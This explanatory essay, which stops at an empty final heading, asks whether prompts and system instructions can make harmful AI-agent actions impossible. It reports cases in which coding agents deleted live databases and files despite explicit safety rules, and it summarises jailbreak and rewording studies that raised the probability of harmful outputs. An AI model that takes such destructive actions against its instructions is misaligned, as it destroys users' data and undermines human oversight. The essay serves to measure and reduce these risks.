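# Whether prompts and system instructions can stop an AI agent from producing harmful outputs

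## What a prompt, a system instruction and fine-tuning each change

A language model is a program that, given a text, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that some of what the model writes turns into actions, such as changing a file, sending an email or deleting a database table. Developers limit agents largely by adding safety instructions, which are sentences that forbid some behaviour, and by training the model to comply with instructions of this kind. It is less clear whether this makes the agent unable to produce the harmful action or only makes the action rarer.

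In two reported incidents, AI coding agents deleted live databases despite safety instructions. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the software company Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025), working from Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent had standing instructions not to proceed without human approval. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder, Jer Crane, had put explicit safety rules into the project's configuration.

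Most of the detail in both stories comes from the customer. The "confessions" that made the headlines are weak evidence, because each agent wrote its confession afterwards, on request, by the same process that had produced the deletion command. There is little doubt that the deletions happened, since Replit's chief executive acknowledged the one on his platform and Railway says it has restored PocketOS's data.

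### From context to action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a text from the instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. This text, called the context, is everything the model receives as input for its next output. The software splits the context into tokens, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the output is complete. The output is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it is a tool request, the software executes it, appends the result to the context and starts the next round.

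*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) explains that a tool call is structured text that names a tool and its parameters. Software outside the model intercepts this text and carries it out. The call has no special status inside the model, so the model generates a call that deletes a database in the same way as it generates a polite reply, by sampling tokens.

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy up some test records. The context holds the line about never deleting, the request and a list of tables. The model has written the opening of a database command, and the next token will settle the verb. With invented figures, the model might give 0.97 to a verb that reads data, 0.029 to one that updates it, 0.0004 to one that deletes it, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. In 9,996 draws out of 10,000 nothing gets deleted. In the other four, the following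 tokens fill in a table name, the software recognises a complete tool call, and the table is gone. Nothing in this basic loop compares the finished command with the sentence that forbids it. Whatever effect the sentence had, it had already, on those figures. (Developers can add a check or a lock outside the model, an enforced limit, but that is a different kind of measure. They can also have the software discard the least likely tokens before it draws, which goes by the name of truncation.)

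### Text in the context, numbers in the weights

The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed at the start of the context. Bolin writes that every item in a Codex prompt has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with system ranked first, then developer, user and assistant. Training pushes the model to follow this ranking, but Evertz and colleagues point out that system and user instructions reach the model as plain text in the same channel, with only special tokens between them and no hard boundary. A user's prompt and a system prompt therefore both change the text on which the model conditions its probabilities. They differ in position, label and who can write them.

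Codex also illustrates the difference between an instruction and what it describes. Before the user's first message, the software inserts a text describing the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands), including which folders the agent may write to. The sandbox software, not this text, enforces the limits. It covers Codex's own command-line tool, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent can be told about restrictions and still have access to a tool that has none.

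A prompt affects the model only while it is in the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which the model summarises an overlong conversation and the agent continues from the summary. It warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details that later prove critical. Software can reinsert the system prompt each time, but the summary may keep only a fragment of a rule that a user typed earlier in the conversation.

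Fine-tuning is further training after a model's first training. It changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each output is in a given context. For a context *x*, an output *y* and weights θ, the model defines a probability p_θ(*y* | *x*). A prompt changes *x*, whoever writes it, while fine-tuning changes θ. A change to θ can alter the model's behaviour in every context, including those nobody thought of, and it remains when the prompt is gone.

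When a safety instruction in a system prompt works, that is partly because of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on conversations with labelled roles, in which, as Evertz and colleagues describe, system-level instructions take priority over user input. This training is largely why the model treats a system prompt as an instruction. Without it, the model would mostly treat "never delete anything" as text to continue.

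### Possible outputs and harmful probability

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the context and the tokens already written:

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) · p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) · …

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token output whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.002 comes up on average once in 10,000 draws. The set of possible outputs in a context, called the support, contains every output with a probability above zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so removing an output from the set requires at least one of its tokens to have a probability of exactly zero at the point where the software would draw it. Lowering the tokens' probabilities without reaching zero makes the output rarer but does not remove it.

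The next ingredient is a harm test, h(*x*, *y*), which equals 1 if output *y* counts as harmful in context *x* and 0 if it does not. The harmful probability is the total probability of all the outputs that the test labels as harmful:

H(*x*) = Σ p(*y* | *x*), summed over all *y* with h(*x*, *y*) = 1

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines this quantity for outputs up to a fixed length and calls it harmful reachability. The sum matters because many different outputs can cause the same harm. An agent can destroy a database through a database command, a script or a request to the hosting company's interface. In the PocketOS case, the deletion went through the hosting company's interface. The rule quoted afterwards in the agent's text, as given in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, named destructive commands in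 git, a program that keeps the history of code. One can argue that the rule plainly covered the deletion in spirit, but an instruction could well make the wording it names less likely while having less effect on other harmful wordings, and H(*x*) includes them all.

In these terms, the question is whether adding a safety instruction to context *x*, which gives a new context *x*′, makes H(*x*′) zero or only smaller than H(*x*). For fine-tuning, we compare the old weights with the new ones, and the comparison has to hold across all the contexts the agent might encounter.

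Nobody can compute H(*x*) in full for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different outputs of 100 tokens. Kapoor and colleagues follow only the most likely tokens at each step, add up the harmful probability on the branches they keep, and count the rest as unknown. This gives a usable estimate for the likely part of the distribution, but it cannot show that the harmful probability is zero, because very rare outputs are in the part they discard.

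### The same command, harmful and harmless

The harm test considers context because the output alone rarely shows whether it is harmful. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to delete a file with a given number. The command is routine cleanup if the user asked for old files to be deleted, but the same command destroys data if it comes from a stranger's text and serves no purpose of the user's. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) makes the same point about deleting emails, which may be right or wrong depending on what the email says, the goal, and whether the account is private or belongs to an employer.

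This is also why a developer cannot simply block the agent from using the word "delete". Siu and colleagues note that filtering such patterns blocks legitimate clean-up as well as attacks.

The same text can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, as the PocketOS case shows. The agent's later text attributed the deletion to a guess that it would affect only the staging environment, a test copy of the software. Had that been true, the same call would have done little damage. It was harmful because of how Railway's storage was connected to the live database, and by the agent's account, nothing it had read described that connection. Siu and colleagues deal with this by defining an "execution context" that includes the state of the outside systems and a record of who has permission to do what. One can keep the shorter notation h(*x*, *y*) by treating the situation as fixed along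 with the text, but the model still reads only the text, so an agent can do harm even when nothing it has read shows that it is breaking its instructions.

### Not observed, very unlikely, impossible

People who say that an agent "won't" delete the database may mean any of three things.

People who say an agent won't produce harmful outputs may mean that no one has seen it produce one, in tests or in use. If an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output on each run, a tester who makes 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none. A single refusal is even weaker evidence, since it establishes only that this particular output was safe, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

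They may mean that it is very unlikely, so H(*x*) is small but above zero. This is a claim about the model, and a clean record is evidence for it. The evidence is stronger when the record is longer and the tests are closer to the contexts of actual use.

Or they may mean that a harmful output is impossible, so H(*x*) = 0. No number of runs without a harmful output can establish this, because a small enough nonzero probability could produce the same record. Establishing it requires an argument about how the system works. The claim also needs to specify which contexts it covers, since an output that is impossible in one context may be possible in another that differs by a sentence.

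A harmful action can also be made impossible even if the model can still produce the output that requests it. After the Replit incident, the chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the changes he announced included automatically separating development databases from live ones. Such a separation doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the model may still write the same command, but the command no longer reaches the live data.

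### Two meanings of "capacity"

The word *capacity* is similarly ambiguous in the claim that instructions cannot remove an agent's capacity for harm. It can mean knowledge or skill, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call capability. A system has a capability if it would usually succeed if it tried. They contrast this with propensity, the system's behavioural tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the same distinction and argue that capability and propensity together determine how safe a system is. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Its procedure uses system prompts to change a model's propensity, shifting the model along a seven-point scale of some tendency.

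Capacity can also mean having some chance of doing something harmful, that is, H(*x*) > 0. This is a much weaker condition than a propensity in the ordinary sense. If an agent deletes a database once in a billion runs, the deletion is among its possible outputs, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that the agent *tends* to delete databases.

The claim about capacity is nearly trivial if it refers to skill, because a sentence in the context doesn't change the weights. A model that can write a deletion command can still write one after reading "never delete anything". The claim is substantive, and people can reasonably disagree about it, if it refers to the chance of harm. An agent also doesn't need much skill to cause harm. Judging by the agent's text, the trouble at PocketOS arose because the agent lacked information about what the storage was connected to.

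### Three routes to a harmful output

A *jailbreak* is input that a user writes to make a model do something its training or instructions forbid. Siu and colleagues use the word only for requests that the model should refuse in any context, and call a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions "direct prompt injection".

Here, *prompt injection* means text in a document, message or tool result that leads an agent to act against the wishes of the person it works for. Outside text can contain instructions without being prompt injection. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, an agent that follows the oven temperature in a recipe its user chose is doing its job.

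An agent can cause harm through *ordinary error*, without an attacker. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account from a Reddit post that has since been deleted. The developer described telling an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained links to the originals, and the agent's clean-up followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files.

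Someone who writes a jailbreak or a prompt injection is searching for a context *x* in which the probability of harmful output, H(*x*), is high. Ordinary errors arise in everyday work, where H(*x*) may be low but the agent produces many outputs.

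## Why a prompt makes an output less likely but not impossible

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, which can be any positive or negative number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature spreads it out. The usual argument that no prompt can remove an output starts from this formula and has three premises:

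1. The softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.
2. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of positive numbers is positive.
3. A prompt changes the scores but keeps them finite.

It follows that every output keeps some probability, whatever the prompt.

Every token's score is finite because the model computes it by multiplying and adding finite numbers. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, write this last step as **Wx** + **b**, where **x** is a list of numbers that condenses the whole context, and **W** and **b** contain fixed weights for each token. A prompt changes **x** but not **W** or **b**. If no token's score ever falls more than 40 points below the top score,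 then at temperature 1 every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of at least about 10⁻²², whatever the prompt.

### "Ask" or "delete"

Suppose an agent has found duplicate records, and its next token determines whether it asks the user about them or deletes them. For simplicity, this example uses invented scores, a temperature of 1, and only two possible tokens, "ask" and "delete". The odds then depend only on the difference between the two scores, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring token by about 2.7.

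Without any instruction the scores are equal, so the agent deletes half the time. The developer adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to ask before it deletes anything, which lowers the score of "delete" by 10. Its probability falls to 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000. A few rounds later, a tool returns an error message reporting that the duplicates are blocking an update. The message raises the score of "delete" by 6, which leaves it 4 points behind, with a probability of 1.8%. Then the agent reads a log file that describes an earlier clean-up. This raises the score by another 2 points and the probability to 12%, about one in eight.

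The instruction is still in the context, unchanged, and still lowers the score of "delete" by 10. Without it, "delete" would by now be 8 points ahead, with a probability of 99.97%. The instruction greatly reduces that probability, but the agent still deletes the records in one run out of eight.

The example simplifies by adding up the effects of different texts, but in a real model one text can change how the model responds to another. If a good instruction mentions error messages, for instance, the error could raise the score of "ask" instead. The example shows what the formula allows, but one would have to measure a particular model to learn how its scores move.

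### Decoding rules that produce exact zeros

The most serious objection is that agents often don't sample from the unmodified softmax distribution. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the token with the highest score. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. Each context then has exactly one possible output, and all others have a probability of zero. A prompt that moves "delete" from just above "ask" to just below it removes the deletion completely in that context, so the argument's conclusion is false for this kind of software.

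Top-p truncation also produces zeros. The software sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches *p*, and discards the rest. With *p* at 0.95, the example comes out like this:

| What the context holds | "Delete" relative to "ask" | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.95 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0 | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| With the instruction | −10 | 0.0045% | 0 | 0 |
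| With the error message | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| With the log file | −2 | 12% | 12% | 0 |

When "delete" has a probability of 1.8%, "ask" has more than 95%, so the software drops "delete". When "delete" reaches 12%, "ask" has only 88%, so the software keeps "delete" at its full probability. In this two-token case, truncation holds the chance of "delete" at zero until its original probability passes 5%, then the chance jumps to just over 5%. A tester therefore sees no change in the agent's behavior while the original probability rises from 0.0045% to 4.9%.

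Whether the software removes a token also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. In a larger vocabulary, "ask" might have 50%, two other harmless verbs 30% and 14%, and "delete" 1.8%. The first three add up to only 94%, so the software keeps "delete", although it removed "delete" at the same probability in the two-token example. Truncation removes tokens that are unlikely compared with the alternatives, whether or not they are harmful.

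Kapoor and colleagues gave four small open models 100 harmful requests. None of the models produced a harmful answer with greedy decoding, but the probability of a harmful output under sampling was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures describe openings that look harmful more than complete harmful answers, because the researchers followed at most two tokens at each step, for eight steps, and had another language model judge the results. Sampling truncated with the same cut-offs could still have produced those openings.

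The premise that an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities also has exceptions. It holds by definition when the software draws one token at a time, but software that generates several candidate outputs and picks one follows a different distribution. A length limit makes any longer output impossible, but it offers little protection because a deletion command takes only a few tokens.

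The argument therefore applies only to the model's own distribution. With truncation or greedy decoding, a prompt can prevent the software from selecting an output, but only in that context, and an agent's context changes with every tool result. To rely on this, a developer would need to know that "delete" stays below the cut-off in every context the agent will encounter.

In general that is very hard to check. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, consider a given model, query and answer, and ask whether some text of limited length, placed before the query, makes greedy decoding produce exactly that answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves all its cases in reasonable time as they grow. Showing that no such text leads to a particular deletion command amounts to proving that the answer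 is no. The result concerns worst cases, and the proof constructs transformers for the purpose, so a particular model could be easier to check. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models.)

### Rounding, and tokens that can never rank first

Computer arithmetic can also round a probability to zero. In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest number above zero is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than roughly 100 points below the top gets a probability of exactly zero. In the 16-bit format called half precision, the limit is only about 17 points. The premise that every finite score yields a positive probability is therefore not strictly true on a real computer. This rounding does little to prevent the deletion, because neither format gives a token 10 points below the top a probability of zero, and a gap wide enough to produce a zero in one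 context can be narrower in the next.

Rounding also doesn't rule out long outputs, although their probabilities are tiny. If each token in a 100-token output has a probability of 0.3, the whole output has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which is less than the smallest positive number that a 32-bit float can store. Agents write such outputs all the time, because the software draws the tokens one by one and doesn't have to multiply their probabilities.

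A zero that held in every context would be much more useful. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey found something close to it in *Stolen Probability* (2020), where they proved that a language model can contain words that never rank first in any context. If each token is a point in space and the context is a direction, then a token's score depends on how far out its point lies in that direction, leaving aside a small constant for each token. A point in the middle of the cloud is never the farthest out in any direction, so greedy decoding can never produce that token.

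Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small models of an older design, which represented words as points with between 50 and 200 dimensions. For each model, they recorded the highest probability each word reached, then averaged the top 500 values for words in the middle of the cloud and the top 500 for words outside it. In the weakest model, the averages were 0.004% for words in the middle and 44.3% for words outside it. In the strongest, they were 40.0% and 97.3%. The effect is real but shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. It only keeps a word's probability below that of some other word, so ordinary sampling can still produce the word.

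Grivas and colleagues then searched 150 public models using an exact method. They found no such tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same check on two more language models and finding none. Agents now run on much larger models, which generally use more dimensions, and this should make such tokens even rarer. The affected tokens were mostly rare fragments and stray characters, so a common word like "delete" is unlikely to be among them.

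### Why banning tokens does not ban harm

Grivas and colleagues found tokens that greedy decoding could never produce, including one that covers nearly all of the Russian word for "preliminary". They expected its absence to have little effect on the translations, because the model could use other tokens instead.

Banning specific tokens does not rule out a harmful output either. Software can forbid a token, in effect setting its score to minus infinity, so the premise that scores stay finite no longer holds. But if a developer bans the token for "delete", the model can still write the word with a capital letter, build it from two other tokens, or do the same damage with another command.

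To reduce the probability of harmful outputs to zero in this way, the developer would have to forbid at least one token in every harmful output. But harmful outputs consist of ordinary tokens. A deletion command contains a verb, a table name and some punctuation, and an email that leaks a customer's address contains a greeting, a street and a number. Forbidding enough tokens to block every harmful output would leave the agent very few tokens to write with.

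### How far a prompt can move the probabilities

Even if a prompt can't reduce the probability of a harmful output to zero, it might make it so low that the remaining risk hardly matters. How low a prompt can make it, and how easily other text can undo the prompt's effect, are separate questions.

Bhargava and colleagues treated the prompt as a control signal and studied which outputs it could steer a model to produce. They took passages from Wikitext, a standard text dataset, and searched by computer for short prompts that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. With at most ten tokens of prompt, this worked for the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time, and for the 75 tokens that originally had the highest probability at least 85% of the time. Some of the tokens that originally had the lowest probability became the most likely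 after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

So a low probability in one context is weak evidence of a low probability in another. However, the three models tested are old and small by current standards, and the search could use strings that mean nothing to a human reader. The experiment shows that such prompts exist, but not how often an ordinary error message or log file has a comparable effect.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found limits on the other side. A transformer works in layers, and in each layer every position in the text collects information from other positions as a weighted average. The weights, called attention, come from a softmax too, so they are positive and add up to one. Petrov and colleagues show that when a prompt stands in front of some text, it takes a share *a* of the attention in the first layer and scales down the rest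 evenly. If a position gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, and the prompt takes a quarter, the two words are left with 45% and 30%. For a prompt of one token, the result at that position is

*t*′ = *a*·*v* + (1 − *a*)·*t*

where *t* is the result without the prompt and *v* is a fixed contribution from the prompt. Since *a* stays below one, the prompt can't block out the rest of the text in this layer. In later layers a prompt can also change the proportions of attention, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can.

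Petrov and colleagues studied this experimentally with prefix-tuning, a method that inserts optimised numbers at every layer of the model instead of using the words of a prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, had already described it as more expressive than text prompts. Any text prompt corresponds to some prefix of this kind, so if no prefix of a given length can make the model perform a task, no text prompt of that length can either.

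Researchers trained a small transformer on four tasks with lists of numbers: sorting them in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one and adding two. The input didn't specify the task, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to 0% or 1%. The model could still do the other three, since its weights hadn't changed and a different prefix brought each task back.

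Another small model had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a prefix it scored 0%. A larger model had been trained on all four tasks. When given a prefix, it could combine two of them, sorting a list and then adding one to each number, with 93% accuracy. On a new task, counting how often each number occurs, it reached 1%.

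Bhargava and colleagues found that short prompts could make almost any likely token the most probable one, but Petrov and colleagues found tasks that no prefix they trained could get the model to perform. I think these results are compatible, because Bhargava's prompts only had to produce one token after one passage, while Petrov's prefixes had to make the model follow a rule on every input.

A safety instruction works well if training has already given the model the habit of asking before it acts, because the prompt then only has to select that habit.

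There are also too few prompts to produce every rule one might want. Under greedy decoding, one-token prompts can produce at most one behaviour for each token in the vocabulary. There are vastly more ways to assign an answer to every possible input, so most conceivable rules have no short prompt that produces them exactly. This count doesn't show whether "never delete without asking" is one of those rules. Petrov and colleagues also note that they mostly studied toy problems, and that their results may not apply to a text prompt placed after the content, such as an error message that arrives later in an agent's run.

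Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. They argue that a trained model behaves like a Bayesian predictor, using the prompt as evidence about which of the kinds of text it met in training it is now reading. They conclude that some of the limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights. This view fits the softmax argument, since evidence that is merely improbable under a hypothesis makes the hypothesis less credible without ruling it out.

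The length of a prompt matters too. Yu and colleagues prove that when an output is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average fit between the model's predictions and that output, because its effect fades in the later part. If the prompt is far longer than the query and the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to different queries of the same length that end in the same token. A two-line rule could therefore have less effect later in a long run, and a developer can't fix this by adding rules indefinitely. But the theorems only guarantee these effects beyond some length, which depends on the model and may exceed anything an agent meets in practice. They also don't conflict with earlier proofs that prompts can make a transformer compute almost anything, since those proofs use specially built transformers or prompts made of freely chosen numbers.

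### Absurd outputs are possible too

The softmax argument applies to every output. By the same three premises, an agent that a user has asked to tidy some test records could reply with a chapter of *Moby-Dick* spelled backwards. If that reply were 1,000 tokens long and each token had a one-in-a-million probability, the whole reply would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. It will never happen in practice, so preventing it isn't worth any effort.

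The deletion needs only one unlikely token, after which the table name and punctuation follow almost automatically. In the example, that token's probability was between 0.0045% and 12% once the instruction was in place. The argument shows that the deletion is possible at either probability, but doesn't distinguish between them. It also applies to good outputs, so no jailbreak can bring the probability of "ask" to zero, though a good one can still make it very low.

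Even if no prompt can remove a harmful output, concluding that the agent will eventually produce it requires knowing how probable the output is in the contexts the agent actually meets and how many times the agent will run. The model's use of a softmax doesn't determine either number.

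## When a very small probability can be treated as zero

Engineers rarely require that failure be impossible. People use bridges, aircraft and medicines despite their risks because those risks are small enough for the purpose. By this standard, the softmax argument may be correct and still not matter much. A developer who learns that an agent could delete the database mostly wants to know how often it will. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also write in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment depends on how often such events might occur, not on whether they can.

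Practically everyone in computing treats a small probability as zero when testing whether large numbers are prime. Programs that create encryption keys need large primes, and many check candidates with the Miller–Rabin test, which relies on random draws and occasionally passes a number that isn't prime. Such a number passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes 40 rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. This bound is proven for every such number, including one that an attacker picked, and the rounds are independent because the program makes a new random draw each time.

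Nobody has a comparable theorem for the probability that a real language model produces a harmful output. Someone has to measure that probability in contexts like those the agent will encounter, then work out what it adds up to over all the agent's runs.

### From one run to many

If each run has a harmful probability of *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

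1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the probability of failure is one in a million per run, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is about 63%. This is easily confused with the expected number of failures, *n* · *p*, where *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the probability of failure per run. Here the expected number is exactly one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) confuse the two in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where they give the chance in this case as about 1. The two numbers are close only when *n* · *p* is well below one.

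Each step an agent takes counts as a draw. If the chance of a harmful action is one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one in a 500-step task is 4.9%. In the earlier "ask" or "delete" example, the instruction reduced the probability of deletion to about one in 22,000. An agent that makes 40 such decisions a day has about a 48% chance of deleting something within a year, even if no error message or log file raises the probability.

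Popular services make far more draws than this. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day, and a one-in-a-billion failure would occur two or three times a day.

The probability also differs from run to run, so a more general formula multiplies the separate chances of success:

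1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "aggregate risk" for the probability that at least one run produces a harmful output. Suppose 999,999 runs each have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful output, and one run has a 30% chance. The aggregate risk is about 30%, nearly all of it from that one run. But many small probabilities can also add up to a high aggregate risk when no single run is likely to be harmful, as Jones and colleagues found for some harmful answers.

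### Failures that come in clusters

Real agents' failures are not independent. An agent rereads its earlier outputs at every step, so if it wrongly concludes that it is in a test environment, it may keep acting on that conclusion. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, and the same confusing error message can reach thousands of them on the same day.

Suppose one firm in 100 has labelled its live storage misleadingly, and an agent working there has a 1% chance of deleting something at each step. At the other 99 firms, the risk is zero. The average probability per step is one in 10,000. For a firm chosen at random, the chance of at least one deletion in 500 steps is about 1%, compared with 4.9% if every step at every firm independently carried the average risk. At the affected firm, the chance is over 99%, with five deletions expected if nobody intervenes.

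Clustering of this kind makes most users more likely to have a trouble-free record, but it makes the trouble worse for the rest. This is a good reason to have somebody watch, since a person who notices the first deletion can stop the agent before it deletes more. Clustering also makes testing less informative. A developer who tries the agent at 50 of these firms has a 61% chance of testing none of the affected ones, however many steps the agent takes at each. More steps in the same context improve the estimate for that context only.

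Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to write jailbreaks, and estimated the probability of a harmful output for every version. Ordinary rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 0.28 with the worst of the 25 wordings. That is the worst case for a single request, and the lowest estimates are uncertain because each rests on 1,000 samples from an altered model. Still, a probability of one in a million for one wording is weak evidence about the probability for another.

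### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes *N* independent test runs without a failure. If its harmful probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

If an agent completes a thousand runs with no harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful output is about 0.3% per run. If the true probability were any higher, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

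To keep the chance of a failure in the next *n* runs below 1%, *p* has to be below about 0.01/*n*. Under the bound, showing this from clean tests alone takes about 300 · *n* runs, or 300 times as many as the period it is meant to cover.

A perfect score on a safety test may establish little. The French company Mistral offered an early safety prompt, four sentences that developers could choose to place before the conversation. It told the model to assist with care, respect and truth and to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* reports that with this prompt the company's models declined every question in an adversarial set supplied by the community. Mistral has since deprecated the option and recommends separate moderation tools instead.

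Mistral doesn't say how many prompts it tested, so the result gives no definite upper bound on the failure rate. The bound would be about 3% with 100 prompts and about 0.3% with 1,000. Either figure would also assume that the prompts were a random sample of what users would later send, but people who already knew what to ask for assembled the collection, so it is hardly a random sample. Mistral also doesn't say how often the models refused the same questions without the safety prompt, so the score doesn't show how much the prompt's four sentences contributed.

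### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests take one answer per question, often with greedy decoding. To find out what this misses, Angell and colleagues gave five models trained to refuse harmful requests 313 such requests, none of them a jailbreak. They took one greedy answer to each request and then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. They used an automatic judge to identify the harmful answers.

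| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have at least one answer flagged for 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But the experiment needs a far more accurate judge than an ordinary test does, because a single flagged answer is enough to count a request.

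The alternative is to add up the model's own probabilities, as Kapoor and colleagues did with their tree of likely continuations. They kept one or two tokens at each of eight steps. If those tokens had always held 99% of the probability, the tree would have covered at least 92% of the distribution, but it covered less where they held less. The figures leave out the discarded branches, so each is a minimum if the judge's verdicts were correct.

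Kapoor and colleagues gave their four models the plain requests and the same requests wrapped in each of 18 known jailbreak templates. They recorded the highest probability of a harmful output under any template.

| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | Harmful probability, worst of 18 templates | Requests for which some template worked in sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
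| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Even the lowest of these figures is too high to treat as zero. At 0.002 per attempt, 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of producing at least one harmful opening. Mistral-7B was by far the worst model on plain requests, but both Qwen models did worse than it with the attack templates, so a low probability on plain requests didn't predict a low one under attack.

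Kapoor and colleagues tested whether harmful openings predict harmful complete answers. They sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with a higher harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). The tree was less reliable for choosing a single jailbreak. In one automated search, 73.3% of the runs against a DeepSeek model found at least one jailbreak that worked, but the candidate with the highest harmful probability worked in only 31.7% of them.

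The judge for the tree was Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models under test, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that their figures depend on the exact judge. If the judge wrongly flagged openings that made up 0.2% of the probability, that error alone would account for Llama's 0.002.

A person can correct some of these errors, because a rare-event test flags few enough outputs for someone to read them all. The harmful outputs that a judge misses are much harder to find, since they are scattered among millions that passed. Detection is easier when an agent's harm is concrete, because a program can check for it directly, for example by checking whether a database table still exists.

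### Estimating what is too rare to sample

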